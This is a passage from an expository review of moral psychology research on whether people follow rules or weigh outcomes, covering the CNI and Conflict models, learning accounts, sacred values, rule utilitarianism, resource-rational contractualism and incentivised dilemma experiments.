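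Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin criticised the model in 2020. When the norm required action, participants had to interfere with someone else's decision, sometimes that of a colleague or superior. They might hold back to avoid hurting the person's feelings, overstepping their own authority or provoking retaliation, and the model includes none of these motives. Baron and Goodwin also pointed to "perverse" answers, which go against both the norm and the consequences. If many participants give such answers, they may be reading the stories differently from the researchers.

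The table shows another problem. Switching from a harmful action to a beneficial one raises the chance of acting by exactly 30 percentage points, whether the norm forbids action or requires it, because the model uses one C for all four cases. But in some cases the harm would save five lives, and in others it would spare people mild discomfort. It would be strange if people were equally likely to base their answers on either benefit. The model also uses one N, as if people felt a duty to prevent a killing as strongly as a duty not to kill.

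Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested these assumptions in a 2024 paper. With four cases and two possible answers, a study yields only four independent percentages, too few to estimate a separate C and N for each case. So they let participants skip a dilemma when they couldn't decide. This third option raised the number of independent percentages to eight, enough for the eight parameters in their best model. That model fitted the data better than the version that kept C and N constant, even allowing for its extra complexity.

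### Being torn

The CNI model also cannot represent a person who is torn between consequences and norms. If she considers the consequences, they determine her response, whatever she thinks of the norm. In Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's newer Conflict model, when norms and consequences favour different answers, the participant may notice the conflict. If she notices it but cannot resolve it, she skips the dilemma. If she resolves it, she follows the consequences with probability C/(C + N) and the norm otherwise.

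In this example, C is still 0.3 and N is still 0.5. She notices the conflict 60% of the time and resolves 90% of the conflicts she notices. In 100 such dilemmas, she notices the conflict in 60, skips 6 of those, and decides about 20 by consequences and 34 by the norm. In the other 40, she decides as in the earlier model.

The researchers rewrote the dilemmas to meet Baron and Goodwin's criticism. Participants could now reverse a choice an assistant had made for them, instead of opposing a colleague. This reduced perverse answers. In the first experiment, 787 people judged 24 of these dilemmas over two sessions a week apart. The Conflict model predicted their answers better than a CNI model with an added skip option.

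Participants also read how two fictional participants criticised each other's answers, and chose which of the two deserved to be paid. From these choices, the researchers sorted the real participants into four groups. About 54% sided with the defender of the rule, and 22% with the defender of the better outcome. Another 10% supported the rule when the victim's death was the means of saving the others, but preferred the better outcome when his death was a side effect. The remaining 14% leaned neither way, but thought people have a duty to make sacrifices for strangers. A theory that divides people into only a rule-based type and an outcome-based type would leave out the last two groups.

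The second experiment tested whether the model measures conflict. Its 1,013 participants read either that people typically skip at most 10% of the dilemmas that leave them undecided, or that people skip at least 25%. The first group skipped about 2% of the conflicting dilemmas and the second about 13%. As intended, the instruction mainly changed the estimated chance of resolving a conflict, not the chance of noticing one. Participants said they felt about two points more torn, on a seven-point scale, when norms and consequences favoured different answers. But the estimated chance that a person noticed conflict was only weakly related to how torn that person reported feeling, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.13 in the two groups.

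In a third experiment with 605 people, those who could skip were more confident in the answers they gave. Without that option, some people evidently answer while still undecided, and the CNI model then counts their answers as evidence of their moral tendencies. Even the Conflict model didn't fully capture how much people's answers varied.

These results support only part of Greene's theory. People who sided with the rule also noticed conflicts and resolved them, so their answers weren't unthinking reactions. People who sided with the better outcome did both more often, which fits the idea that they deliberate more. But most participants sided with the rule even after reading arguments for both sides.

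### Forecasts and habits

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, linked outcome-based and rule-based morality to two ways of learning which actions to choose, and Fiery Cushman proposed a similar account that year. A "model-based" system predicts what each action will lead to and picks the one with the best results. A "model-free" system repeats whatever was rewarded before, without predicting results. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* compares the model-based system to planning moves in chess and the model-free system to avoiding a stove that once burned you.

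Suppose a child's parents scold her whenever she pushes someone, and each scolding is worth −10 to her. A simple model-free learner moves the value of pushing halfway towards the latest result each time, so three scoldings lower it from 0 to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. Years later, on the footbridge, pushing still has that value, whatever it would achieve. Her model-based system predicts that pushing will save four lives on balance. Nobody ever scolded her for pulling a lever, so when a lever can divert the trolley, only the prediction affects her choice.

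This account explains why a rule can feel binding even when breaking it would plainly do good. It also blurs the contrast between rules and results, because the value attached to pushing is a record of past results, though this doesn't settle whether moral rules are good shortcuts. The account doesn't rely on the emotional alarm in Greene's theory, since a habit can work without strong feelings.

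Crockett adds a Pavlovian system, which responds reflexively to rewards and punishments. A reflex to hold back from anything threatening could produce the preference for inaction that the CNI model measures, without any rule or habit about the act.

Some direct evidence supports the account. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* reports that people relied more on model-free learning when their choices could hurt someone else. Those who did so more also tended to be more opposed to harming an innocent person for the greater good (correlation 0.37 among 36 people, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.62). This analysis was exploratory. The more recent *Deciding for others* also found that people plan ahead less when they choose for someone else, though this depends on how much they care about others.

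People may also learn from experience whether to trust moral rules or cost-benefit reasoning. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes two models of this learning. In the model-based version, a person estimates how likely each method is to turn out well. If she begins with no opinion, and rules then work out in five of six cases and cost-benefit reasoning in two of six, her confidence under a standard Bayesian estimate would be 6/8, or 75%, in rules and 3/8, or 37.5%, in cost-benefit reasoning. In the model-free version, she keeps only a running value for each method, based on how well it has worked on average. In both versions she chooses between the methods based on past results, although she may follow a rule on a given day without thinking about results.

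People can quickly learn an arbitrary rule and then set it aside to save more lives. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group was shown as a die with the hostages drawn inside its dots. Both groups contained the same number of people, but feedback taught some participants that it was "correct" to save the group on the die with fewer dots, and taught others the reverse. Participants learned these rules within 30 rounds and kept following them when the feedback stopped. In a further experiment with groups of different sizes, people chose to save the larger group even when the rule favoured the smaller one. Participants had only just learned the rule, so this result doesn't tell us how people treat a rule they have followed since childhood.

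### How the brain might divide the work

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which Greene linked to outcome-based judgment, also seems to support planning in general. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which disrupting it with brain stimulation made people worse at analytical problems and at model-based choice. So Greene's deliberation and the learning theorists' forecasting may depend on some of the same brain processes. But stimulation experiments have given mixed results on whether this region causes outcome-based moral judgments. It could contribute by comparing harms and benefits, by suppressing an emotional reaction, or both.

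Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, looked for rule-based processing by studying values that people refuse to sell. In a scanner, 32 participants read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", then chose between each statement and its opposite. After the scan, they learned that they could sell each answer for a price they named between $1 and $100, or refuse to sell it. A dice roll then set an offer, and if it was higher than their price, they got the money and had to sign a document stating the opposite of what they believed. The researchers treated a value as sacred if the participant refused to sell it.

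Statements about sacred values produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to judging right and wrong and to recalling rules. Statements about values that people were willing to sell produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex linked to costs and benefits. If a sacred value were just a very large utility, reading about it should have produced the strongest activity in regions that track how much people value things. When participants read the opposite of a sacred value, the amygdala became more active, which suggests that violating the value upset them. Berns and colleagues conclude that people store sacred values as rules and look them up without calculating.

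That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. These regions do more than recall rules, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is recalling one. Berns and colleagues did check that the result wasn't due to the statements' length or richness of meaning, or to some of them concerning illegal acts. Two other regions that usually track value, the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, didn't respond more to ordinary preferences, the values people would sell, so we can infer little from their failure to respond to sacred values.

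Refusing to sell also cost participants little. Each participant's final payment was the average over all 62 items, so a $100 offer for one item added only about $1.61. Some participants might have sold their "sacred" values if they had been paid the full amount. Berns and colleagues argue against this because fewer people named prices as the amounts approached $100. But that pattern is evidence only about people who would sell for less than $100, not about whether the others would sell for a million.

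### One agent with two processes

Even if there are two processes, a single score could still describe a person's choices, because the processes could together produce consistent choices. In the Conflict model, for example, a person resolves a conflict according to the relative strengths of C and N. If C grows steadily with the number of lives at stake, her choices will look much like those of someone who weighs a duty against a benefit and sometimes makes mistakes.

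The two processes would be a serious problem for a single score if they took turns regardless of the stakes. Suppose Ruth uses her rule-following process on 60% of occasions and her calculating process on the other 40%. She would then keep her promise to her friend 60% of the time, whether breaking it would give strangers 12 units or 1,000. Few people would expect her to behave like that. In the war dilemma, most participants responded to how many soldiers were saved per civilian death, and many did so without contradicting themselves.

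A single score with fixed weights would also fail if people's priorities changed with their state of mind. If Ruth broke her promise for 200 units after an hour's thought but kept it when she had only ten seconds to decide, no fixed bonus for promises could explain both choices, and the theory would need a bonus that grew when she was rushed. The pooled experiments suggest that such changes are small on average, though they could be larger for some people.

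Even if rules and calculation came from two separate processes, that would not show which answer is right, because a quick reaction may reflect years of good experience and careful deliberation may start from bad assumptions. Greene's claim that deontology rationalises alarm-like emotional reactions needs more support than evidence that people give rule-based answers quickly, especially since people who reflect on their reasons can become more sensitive to norms.

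An experiment could test whether hurrying strengthens people's rules or just makes them careless. Capraro describes a study of another kind of choice, in which Sebastian Olschewski and colleagues found that distraction made people less consistent. They warned that researchers may have mistaken this inconsistency for intuition. Suppose Ruth normally breaks her promise 10% of the time when doing so would give strangers 20 units, and 90% of the time when it would give them 100. If hurrying only makes her careless, both figures will move towards 50%, perhaps to 30% and 70%. If it strengthens her rule, both will fall. If the experiment offered only the 100 units, she would keep her promise more often in either case, so the results wouldn't show which explanation was right.

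## Are moral rules shortcuts to good outcomes or fair agreements?

Even if people follow rules with one mental process and weigh results with another, both processes may serve the same aim. A commuter who takes her usual route on most days and studies a map when there are roadworks is trying to get to work both times. Several theories describe morality this way, but they disagree about whether the aim is the greatest total benefit, the agent's own advantage, or terms that everyone affected would accept. Each theory predicts that people with time to think will depart from a rule when doing so better serves that theory's aim, so the theories predict different exceptions.

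### Two levels of moral thinking

The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles from their upbringing and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they work out what would best satisfy everyone's preferences, counting each person equally. Hare imagined an archangel who never needs rules because he knows everything and has no bias in his own favour, and a "prole" who can only think intuitively. Real people are a bit of both. They need critical thinking to choose which principles to live by and to decide what to do when those principles conflict.

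Suppose Ruth is tempted to break a promise 100 times in her life, and breaking it would really do more good in five of those cases, by 40 units each time. If she always keeps her promises, she gives up 200 units. If she judges each case separately, she gains those 200 units, but she also talks herself into breaking 20 promises she should have kept and loses 15 units each time, or 300 in total, so the rule is better. But if one of the five cases is the flood, where breaking the promise gains 990 units, she would give up 1,150 units by always keeping her word. She should add an exception for emergencies, which are hard to mistake for anything else.

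Hare thought that people should choose principles for the situations they are likely to meet. Pushing someone off a bridge almost never saves anybody, so a strong reluctance to push is good to have, and the trolley problem doesn't count against it. His two levels of moral thinking resemble the two processes in Greene's dual-process theory, but Hare also explained what each level is for.

Bernard Williams objected that nobody can keep the two levels of moral thinking separate. If Ruth decides at the critical level that loyalty is just a useful device, she can hardly feel real loyalty on Saturday. This may be less of a problem in practice than it sounds. A parent can know that an eight o'clock bedtime is arbitrary and still be annoyed when a child ignores it.

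### Rules that everyone relies on

In Hare's theory, rules mainly protect people from their own mistakes. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1970s that even people who never made mistakes would need rules to coordinate. Suppose 1,000 people support a good measure, 800 opponents are certain to vote, and voting is a slight nuisance. A utilitarian who considers her own act in isolation should vote only if exactly 800 other supporters do, because otherwise her vote changes nothing. If all the supporters reason like this, the measure may fail.

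Harsanyi's rule utilitarian asks which rule would have the best results if every utilitarian followed it. Suppose 1,000 utilitarians support a measure that needs 801 of their votes to pass. If they all vote, the measure passes, but 199 of them make an unnecessary trip. A better rule is for each of them to vote with a probability of, say, 85%. About 850 then turn out, and the measure fails less than once in 10,000 such elections. This is a kind of universalisation, except that the rule covers only the people committed to it, and the opponents behave as they would have anyway.

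Harsanyi applied the same idea to promises. If Ruth's friend knows that Ruth keeps her word, the friend doesn't need to book a removal firm. The friend gets this benefit before Saturday because of Ruth's character, so it isn't a result of Ruth keeping or breaking the promise on the day. If Ruth were known to reconsider whenever she could gain 2 units for strangers, her friend would book the firm.

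### Rule worship

J. J. C. Smart objected in 1956 that following a rule for the sake of good results, when you know that breaking it would have better results, is "superstitious rule worship". Suppose Ruth has counted every consequence, including the effects on trust, and knows that the food bank is the better choice. If the point of the rule is to do good, she seems to have no reason to follow it.

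Hare could reply that people seldom know this, and are especially likely to think they do when the rule is inconvenient. If Ruth really did know, Hare would accept that breaking the promise was right, though he would expect a well-brought-up person to feel uncomfortable about it. Harsanyi goes further, arguing that a person can't have the benefits of being reliable while reserving the right to recalculate, so Ruth should keep her promise even when she knows that keeping it does slightly less good. Brad Hooker, who defends a similar theory, replies that people can accept it because it fits their considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, without having an overriding aim of doing the most good.

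David Lyons raised a related problem in 1965. If "keep your promises" has good results, then "keep your promises except when breaking them does more good" should have better ones. Adding exceptions like this would turn rule utilitarianism back into judging each act by its results. The usual answer is that every exception makes the rules harder to learn and apply, and makes other people's behaviour harder to predict.

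Psychologists treat rule worship as something to explain rather than as an objection. Jonathan Baron argued in 1994 that people learn rules that usually produce good results and then apply them even where they don't. If so, we would expect people to drop a rule once they see that it achieves nothing. The traffic-light experiment gives this idea limited support. Fewer participants waited when they first had to show that they understood the cost, but most still did, even though the rule helped nobody.

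### Rules that pay

The economist Robert Aumann applied the idea of useful rules to self-interest. In his 2008 theory of "rule-rationality", people adopt rules that serve them well in the situations they usually face, often without choosing them consciously, rather than finding the best act in each situation. For example, a habit of rejecting insulting offers is useful outside the laboratory because other people usually remember who can be pushed around. The same habit loses a player money in an anonymous ultimatum game, where the players will never meet again.

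A fixed habit of giving can't explain why the donors with the sealed envelopes in Zurich gave more when their decision was less likely to count. A rule-rational explanation has to assume they had a subtler habit, such as making generous offers when they probably won't have to pay. That habit would be useful in ordinary life, where other people hear the offer.

David Gauthier argued in 1986 that self-interested people have reason to accept moral constraints. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) explains that he contrasted "straightforward maximisers", who always do what is best for themselves, with "constrained maximisers", who keep mutually beneficial agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of *homo moralis*, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If people can recognise each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers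 cooperate with one another and get 3, while straightforward maximisers find no willing partners and get 1. If they can't, a straightforward maximiser can pose as a cooperator, defect and get 5.

### Heuristics that maximise nothing

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the idea that the rules have a single aim. In his view, people use simple rules of thumb, most of which are not specifically moral, and the results depend on the surroundings in which people use them. Friedrich cites this view, which Gigerenzer calls moral satisficing, as an alternative to explaining moral behaviour by moral rules or maximisation alone.

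One of Gigerenzer's examples is organ donation. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that 12% of Germans were potential donors, compared with more than 99% of Austrians. Germans had to sign up, whereas Austrians were donors unless they opted out. The two peoples probably do not differ that much in altruism or respect for duty. Gigerenzer suggests that both follow the heuristic "if there is a default, do nothing about it".

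Gigerenzer gives another example from 1942, when the commander of a German police battalion in Poland ordered his men to massacre the Jews of a village, but said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. Only about a dozen of roughly 500 did so at once. Gigerenzer thinks that many of the others followed the heuristic "don't break ranks", which in other settings helps people stick together. Fear, ambition and antisemitism may explain as much of their behaviour.

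If Gigerenzer is right, researchers should study which heuristic a setting triggers rather than ask what a rule approximates. But his approach needs an account of how people choose between heuristics, because Ruth could follow either "keep your word" or "help people in danger". It also has trouble explaining why most people in the war dilemma adjusted their answers gradually as the number of soldiers saved per civilian death changed.

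Friedrich's own model keeps maximisation but makes it costly to depart from duty. Suppose duty alone would lead Ruth to break a promise with probability q. If breaking it would do D units more good than keeping it, the odds that she breaks it are

q/(1 − q) · e^(βD),

where β measures how freely she can respond to benefits. Friedrich describes the part that comes from duty as shielding the person from expected utility. If q is 5% and β is 0.02, she breaks her promise about 5% of the time when the strangers' benefit is 12, 24% when it is 100, 70% when it is 200, and almost always when it is 1,000. If hurrying her halves β, the 70% falls to 26%. If q is zero, she never breaks the promise at any stakes, so the same formula covers an absolute constraint. In its application to law, Friedrich leaves β for a legislature or court to set. Psychologists would have to estimate it.

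### What would everyone agree to?

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that rules and calculation are both shortcuts to agreement. The theory appeared online in 2024 and in print, with commentaries, in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026. It starts from a widely shared view that morality exists to help people with different interests live together. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate terms that left each of them better off.

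Contractualist theories can use John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, to work out what rational people would agree to. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first gets nothing and has no reason to accept. Under Nash's solution they get five tokens each. The total falls to $15, but the product of their gains, $5 and $10, is the largest possible.

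The solution also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the first person would get $3 anyway and the second nothing. Each person's gain is then what they get beyond what they would have had without a deal, and the first person now receives 6.5 tokens. People with good alternatives get better terms, as workers do when other firms want to hire them.

This theory gives different advice about promises than utilitarianism does. If Ruth goes to the food bank, her friend loses 10 units and gets nothing in return, so the friend wouldn't release her from the promise, even though the total would rise by 2. Almost any friend would release her for the flood, but to explain this, the theory has to assume either that the friend cares about the people in the flood or that those people also take part in the imagined negotiation. Levine and colleagues allow interests to include concern for others,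 but leave open how people decide who takes part.

### Cheaper ways to agree

Real negotiation takes time, information and goodwill, so people rarely do it. According to Levine and colleagues, people instead use "resource-rational" methods, which make the best use of limited time and mental effort. They can imagine the negotiation or reuse the result of an earlier one. They can also agree on something more general than a single case, such as how much each person's welfare should count or which kinds of act to allow.

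| What the agreement covers | Actually negotiating | Imagining the negotiation | Reusing an earlier agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One case | Two friends discuss who pays for a taxi | Would my colleague mind if I took one of her snacks? | My teacher ignored lateness last week, so she should today |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health agency debates whose treatment to fund | Would my friend feel that I care enough about her? | Parents who treat their children equally work out how to cut a cake |
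| Which acts to allow | Fishermen agree on limits to their catch | What if everybody did that? | Wait your turn |

In this table, the parents' decision about the cake is the example of an outcome-based decision. They calculate which cuts would please the children most, but the equal weight they give each child comes from an earlier understanding. Rule-based decisions take even less effort, because someone who waits her turn doesn't need to consider the negotiation or the results. Universalisation is an imagined negotiation over a rule. Levine and colleagues call this combination a "triple theory" after Derek Parfit, who argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism and contractualism lead to the same principles.

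Treating welfare weights as the terms of a deal explains why they change with the setting. A kindergarten teacher gives his pupils' welfare far more weight than his parents' during the school day, and does the reverse when he visits his parents on holiday. No single set of weights describes him in both settings, because he has agreed to look after the children only at work.

People should think harder when a situation is unusual, when a lot is at stake, or when they expect to gain from reopening the question. Suppose Ruth's rule about promises gives the wrong answer in one case out of 20, and a wrong answer wastes half of what is at stake. By following the rule, she loses a fortieth of the stakes on average. If imagining her friend's reaction takes effort worth 2 units, she should do it only when more than 80 units are at stake. Above 80 units, she considers what her friend would say but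 may still keep the promise. In threshold deontology, by contrast, passing the threshold is enough to permit breaking the rule.

People can also work backwards from a rule to its purpose. Levine and colleagues imagine a village where anyone may take as much water as they like from a nearby well, but only the sick and the pregnant may take more than a bucket a week from a distant one. A visitor can guess that the distant water is scarce and probably cleaner. She could then work out a sensible exception that nobody had mentioned, such as an extra bucket for a newborn baby. The researchers have not yet tested this part of the theory. They have extended the framework to AI systems in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025).

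### Painting the neighbour's house blue

Misyak and Chater (2014) introduced the idea that people imagine negotiations. In *Virtual bargaining*, they proposed that players in a game choose what they would agree to do if they could talk. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *When rules are over-ruled* to study when people think it is acceptable to break a rule.

In their story, a rich stranger asks Hank to do something to his neighbour's property, and Hank has to decide on the spot. Each of 360 participants read one version, in which the stranger either offered a sum between $100 and $1 million or threatened to kill Hank's son if he refused. They judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Another 100 people said how much money they would want to let someone do the same things to their own property.

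About 60% of participants rejected every case they read. The others were more likely to accept an act when the stranger offered more money, and less likely when people wanted more compensation for the damage. Concern for total benefit would produce the same pattern, so participants also said how much Hank should give his neighbour if he accepted. Many said half the money, whatever the damage. Others chose roughly what people wanted as compensation, or the whole sum if the offer was too small to cover it. A neighbour might accept either arrangement. However, some participants might have wanted to spread the money evenly, while others might have felt sorry for the neighbour.

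The next study tested this explanation. In its scenario, Hank has read in the newspaper about a woman called Carol, whose house painters accidentally painted it the wrong colour. A stranger then offers Hank $1 million to paint the house of Steve, a man the stranger has picked at random from the phone book. Of the 163 participants included in the analysis, 42% said the best thing would be for Hank to accept and give some of the money to Steve. Another 42% said he should refuse, 10% would have him pay both Steve and Carol, and 4% would let him keep everything. Nobody would have him pay only Carol. Only 2% would have him give the money to charity, although a charity could probably do more good with $1 million than Steve could.

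Only Steve's agreement matters to whether Hank may paint Steve's house. If Hank simply cared about strangers whose houses had changed colour, Steve and Carol would have equal claims.

Another study described the neighbour either as a reasonable man who would probably agree or as an unreasonable one who would refuse even if he gained from it. The first run, with 145 participants, was inconclusive. In the second, with 582, participants chose to accept and share the money significantly more often when the neighbour was reasonable. Over both runs, the correlation between the neighbour's character and this choice was about 0.29. The benefits to Hank and the damage to the house were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference.

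A rule could still explain most of these answers: don't touch people's property unless they would consent, and pay for any damage. Doctors already follow a similar rule when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. Levine and colleagues can reply that this rule gets its content from what people would agree to, and that a plain rule against touching other people's property gives the wrong answers. The results are good evidence that imagined consent matters to many people's judgments, but weaker evidence that people simulate any bargaining.

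### Destroying a lottery ticket

Participants had nothing at stake in the blue house case, but *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* reports five preregistered online experiments, with 3,636 participants, that include choices with real money at stake. The main game was designed so that concern for agreement, total benefit and rules would each lead to a different choice.

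*Contractualist Moral Decision Making* (Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, 2021) describes a game of this kind. One player can destroy another player's lottery ticket without permission, which releases five extra tickets. She can leave the ticket alone, as a strict rule against destroying other people's property requires. She can destroy it and keep the extra tickets, or give a third player tickets of higher value, which produces the greatest total benefit. Or she can share the five with the ticket's owner, who ends up one ticket ahead if she hands over two.

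According to Le Pargneux, most participants judged that destroying the ticket and sharing was morally best. Many people's own choices also matched what the two players would probably have agreed to. In a separate game, two players who couldn't talk could earn unequal rewards if they coordinated on which of them pressed a button. The roll of a coloured die sometimes gave them an obvious way to choose. People judged the same act more harshly when it went against the die than when the die offered no guidance. There was no explicit rule or promise, so this is better evidence of a tacit agreement than the blue house case.

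Other studies tested whether judgments favour people with more bargaining power. Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman wrote 12 stories in which two people would both benefit if either did something unpleasant, such as being dropped off second from a shared taxi. Across five experiments, participants thought it more appropriate for the person with more bargaining power to ask the other to do it. Total benefit might explain this when the stronger person had less to gain from the deal, because then little is lost either way, but it is harder to see how it explains the result when that person only had a better alternative.

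### Do higher stakes make people think harder?

In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues tested the prediction about stakes with 200 people. In one story, a doctor has a queue of ten patients, and the first in line is never the sickest. All ten patients have milder symptoms in one version and more serious symptoms in the other. In another story, the stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. Participants rated how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it, from 1 to 7.

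| Story | Stakes | Following the rule | Breaking the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in a queue | Low | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Patients in a queue | High | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Ten front doors | Low | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Ten front doors | High | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Higher stakes made breaking the rule more acceptable in both stories, but in the story about the doors, people still thought it better for Hank to refuse $5 million. These averages could have come about without anyone changing their way of thinking. Someone who always imagines what the neighbours would say should also prefer the larger offer, because $500,000 a door is much easier to agree to than $5,000. So should someone who always adds up the benefits and subtracts a fixed penalty for touching other people's property.

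*Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by fitting models to people's answers in a dilemma like Hank's, with varying stakes. The theory was the best fit for about a third of participants, who followed the rule when little was at stake and imagined the negotiation when a lot was. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always imagined the negotiation. A model in which people think harder when *less* is at stake failed to fit the data. So the predicted switch seems to exist, but only in a minority of people. A person who never switches could still be resource-rational if she finds thinking unusually easy or unusually tiring, but testing this would require a separate measure of how hard she finds it.

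High stakes can also be a reason to follow rules. One commentator on the theory points to traffic and air-traffic control, where mistakes in coordination do so much harm that people rely on a rule instead of guessing what others would agree to. In the trolley problem, too, most people refuse to push one person to their death, even though five lives are at stake. They may be thinking of how they would look to others. Jim Everett and colleagues found in 2016 that people tend to place more trust in those who refuse to sacrifice someone than in those who accept the sacrifice.

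### Animals, descendants and bad bargains

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory, with a reply from Levine and colleagues. Several commentaries concern people and animals that can't bargain. A cow can't refuse a deal, and people who will live in 200 years can offer us nothing, yet many of us think we have duties to both. Levine and colleagues concede that the same problem arises with infants, and they think concern for one's own children comes from evolution rather than agreement.

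Concern for strangers who can't bargain has three possible explanations. People may extend a useful habit too far, like a shopkeeper who is as polite to a tourist as to a regular customer. They may want to look like good partners to others who can bargain. Or they may imagine an agreement made behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. If concern for animals, which also can't bargain, is an overextended habit, people should care less about them when they think harder. If it is meant to make people look like good partners, they should care less in private. Neither has to happen if people imagine that they could have been one of the animals.

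Another objection is that rational agreements can be immoral. Someone with no alternative may accept a very low wage in terrible conditions. The deal leaves both sides better off, and Nash's solution itself favours the stronger party, but many people think the employer is doing wrong. Levine and colleagues accept that a simple version of their theory can't explain this reaction. They suggest that people may be applying a rule that a whole society would agree to, because anyone might one day be in the weak position.

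This reply makes the theory harder to refute, which is another of the commentators' concerns. The theory can explain people favouring the stronger party, as in the stories about taxis, as a bargain between the two individuals, and people favouring the weaker party as a bargain over rules for everybody. It needs to specify in advance which bargain people will have in mind. It does make some risky predictions, including the one about stakes, which could have failed in Trujillo and colleagues' study.

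Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, doubts that the ways of deciding form a hierarchy, with real negotiation at the top and remembered rules at the bottom. He argues that mental capacity alone doesn't determine which one people use, and points out that rules and habits persist and influence decisions. Radkani and Saxe, in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, accept the theory and add another shortcut, letting a legitimate representative decide. For example, residents might let an elected council set parking rules instead of negotiating over every space.

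Imaginary agreements also face an older objection. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* repeats Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", and raises the question of why it should give anyone a reason to act. This is a serious problem for a theory of what Hank is morally allowed to do, since Steve never agreed to a blue house, but a theory of people's judgments requires only that they treat a likely agreement as if it counted.

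The most important challenge to the theory's central claim is that other aims could play the same role. One commentary argues that a version of consequentialism that allows for people's limited time and effort might unify rules and calculation just as well. Hare's theory already has this form. The answers about Steve are the best evidence against this alternative, because participants who set the rule aside could have done more good by choosing the charity, and almost none of them did. A follower of Hare could reply that they had switched to another useful rule, "pay the people you harm". To test that, researchers could give participants longer to think, or make the charity's advantage obvious, and see whether more of them choose it.

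## Does the same person favour rules from one situation to the next?

If Ruth gives herself 50 points for keeping a promise, we can predict which promises she will keep. The 50 points would be more useful if we could also use them to predict whether she would tell a lie, pay a bribe or wait at a pointless red light. There are fairly consistent differences in how generous people are, so perhaps there are also consistent differences in how much weight they give to duty. If each person has one such weight, someone who favours rules in one setting will tend to favour them in others.

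Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, tested whether people favour rules consistently by giving each participant six dilemmas in which a rule favoured one option and the results favoured the other. In five of the six, participants earned the same whatever they chose, whereas in most experiments on lying they earn money by lying, which makes it hard to tell a concern for results from greed.

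### Six dilemmas

Four of the dilemmas start from an easy choice. People chose whether the researchers would give 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer or 2 euros to another participant, and 93% chose the charity. In the dilemmas, people could get the better result only by doing something objectionable.

In one situation, participants had to tell another participant that an option would earn him more, when it would cost him the 2 euros and send 15 euros to the charity. In another, they had to submit the statement "I support the destruction of the environment". Nobody would learn who had submitted it, and the researchers promised not to treat the submissions as an opinion poll.

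The bribe decision was more complicated. If a participant sent the charity 15 euros, the person she was paired with would take 2 euros for himself. If she gave him the 2 euros instead, he would arrange for the charity to receive 20 euros. Bribing him therefore raised the charity's total by 5 euros, though the instructions never used the word "bribe".

In the group dilemma, six people had 15 euros set aside for the charity, and the donation was cancelled if any of them took 2 euros for themselves. The participant chose last, knowing that someone had already taken the money. She could either choose the option meant to protect the donation, although it no longer had any effect, or give 2 euros to a stranger.

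The fifth dilemma was a trolley problem with real patients. For 380 euros, the charity Operation ASHA can treat five people in India for tuberculosis, which saves one life on average. The researchers had set aside this sum for patients in one Indian state. Participants could redirect it to another state, where the researchers would triple it, saving three lives instead of one. On the screen, a skull moved along a track towards three figures, and pulling a slider diverted it towards one. Some participants knew that the choice was hypothetical. For the others, the researchers carried out each choice with 10% probability. They carried out 23 choices, which paid for treating 265 patients and should have saved about 53 lives.

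The last dilemma was Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic-light task, in which waiting at every light cost about 2 euros.

| Dilemma | What the rule-based choice gives up | Share who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bribe | 5 euros for the charity | 20% |
| Tuberculosis trolley | Two lives on balance | 22% |
| Group donation | 2 euros for a stranger | 32% |
| Traffic lights | About 2 euros of one's own | 37% |
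| Lie | 15 euros for the charity, less 2 for the other participant | 39% |
| Repugnant statement | 15 euros for the charity, less 2 for another participant | 44% |

Refusing to pay the bribe cost the charity only 5 euros, while refusing to make the statement cost it 15 and gave someone else 2. If both rules had the same weight, more people should have refused the bribe, but more than twice as many refused the statement. The weights must therefore differ between rules, at least for the average person. A person could still generally put more weight on every rule than other people do.

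### Like six unrelated choices

Of the 626 people who took part, mostly students in Bonn, 593 completed both sessions. The researchers excluded the fastest 1%. They also excluded everyone who preferred giving 2 euros to a participant in the easy choice, because the dilemmas would not have made these people choose between rules and results. That left 548 people.

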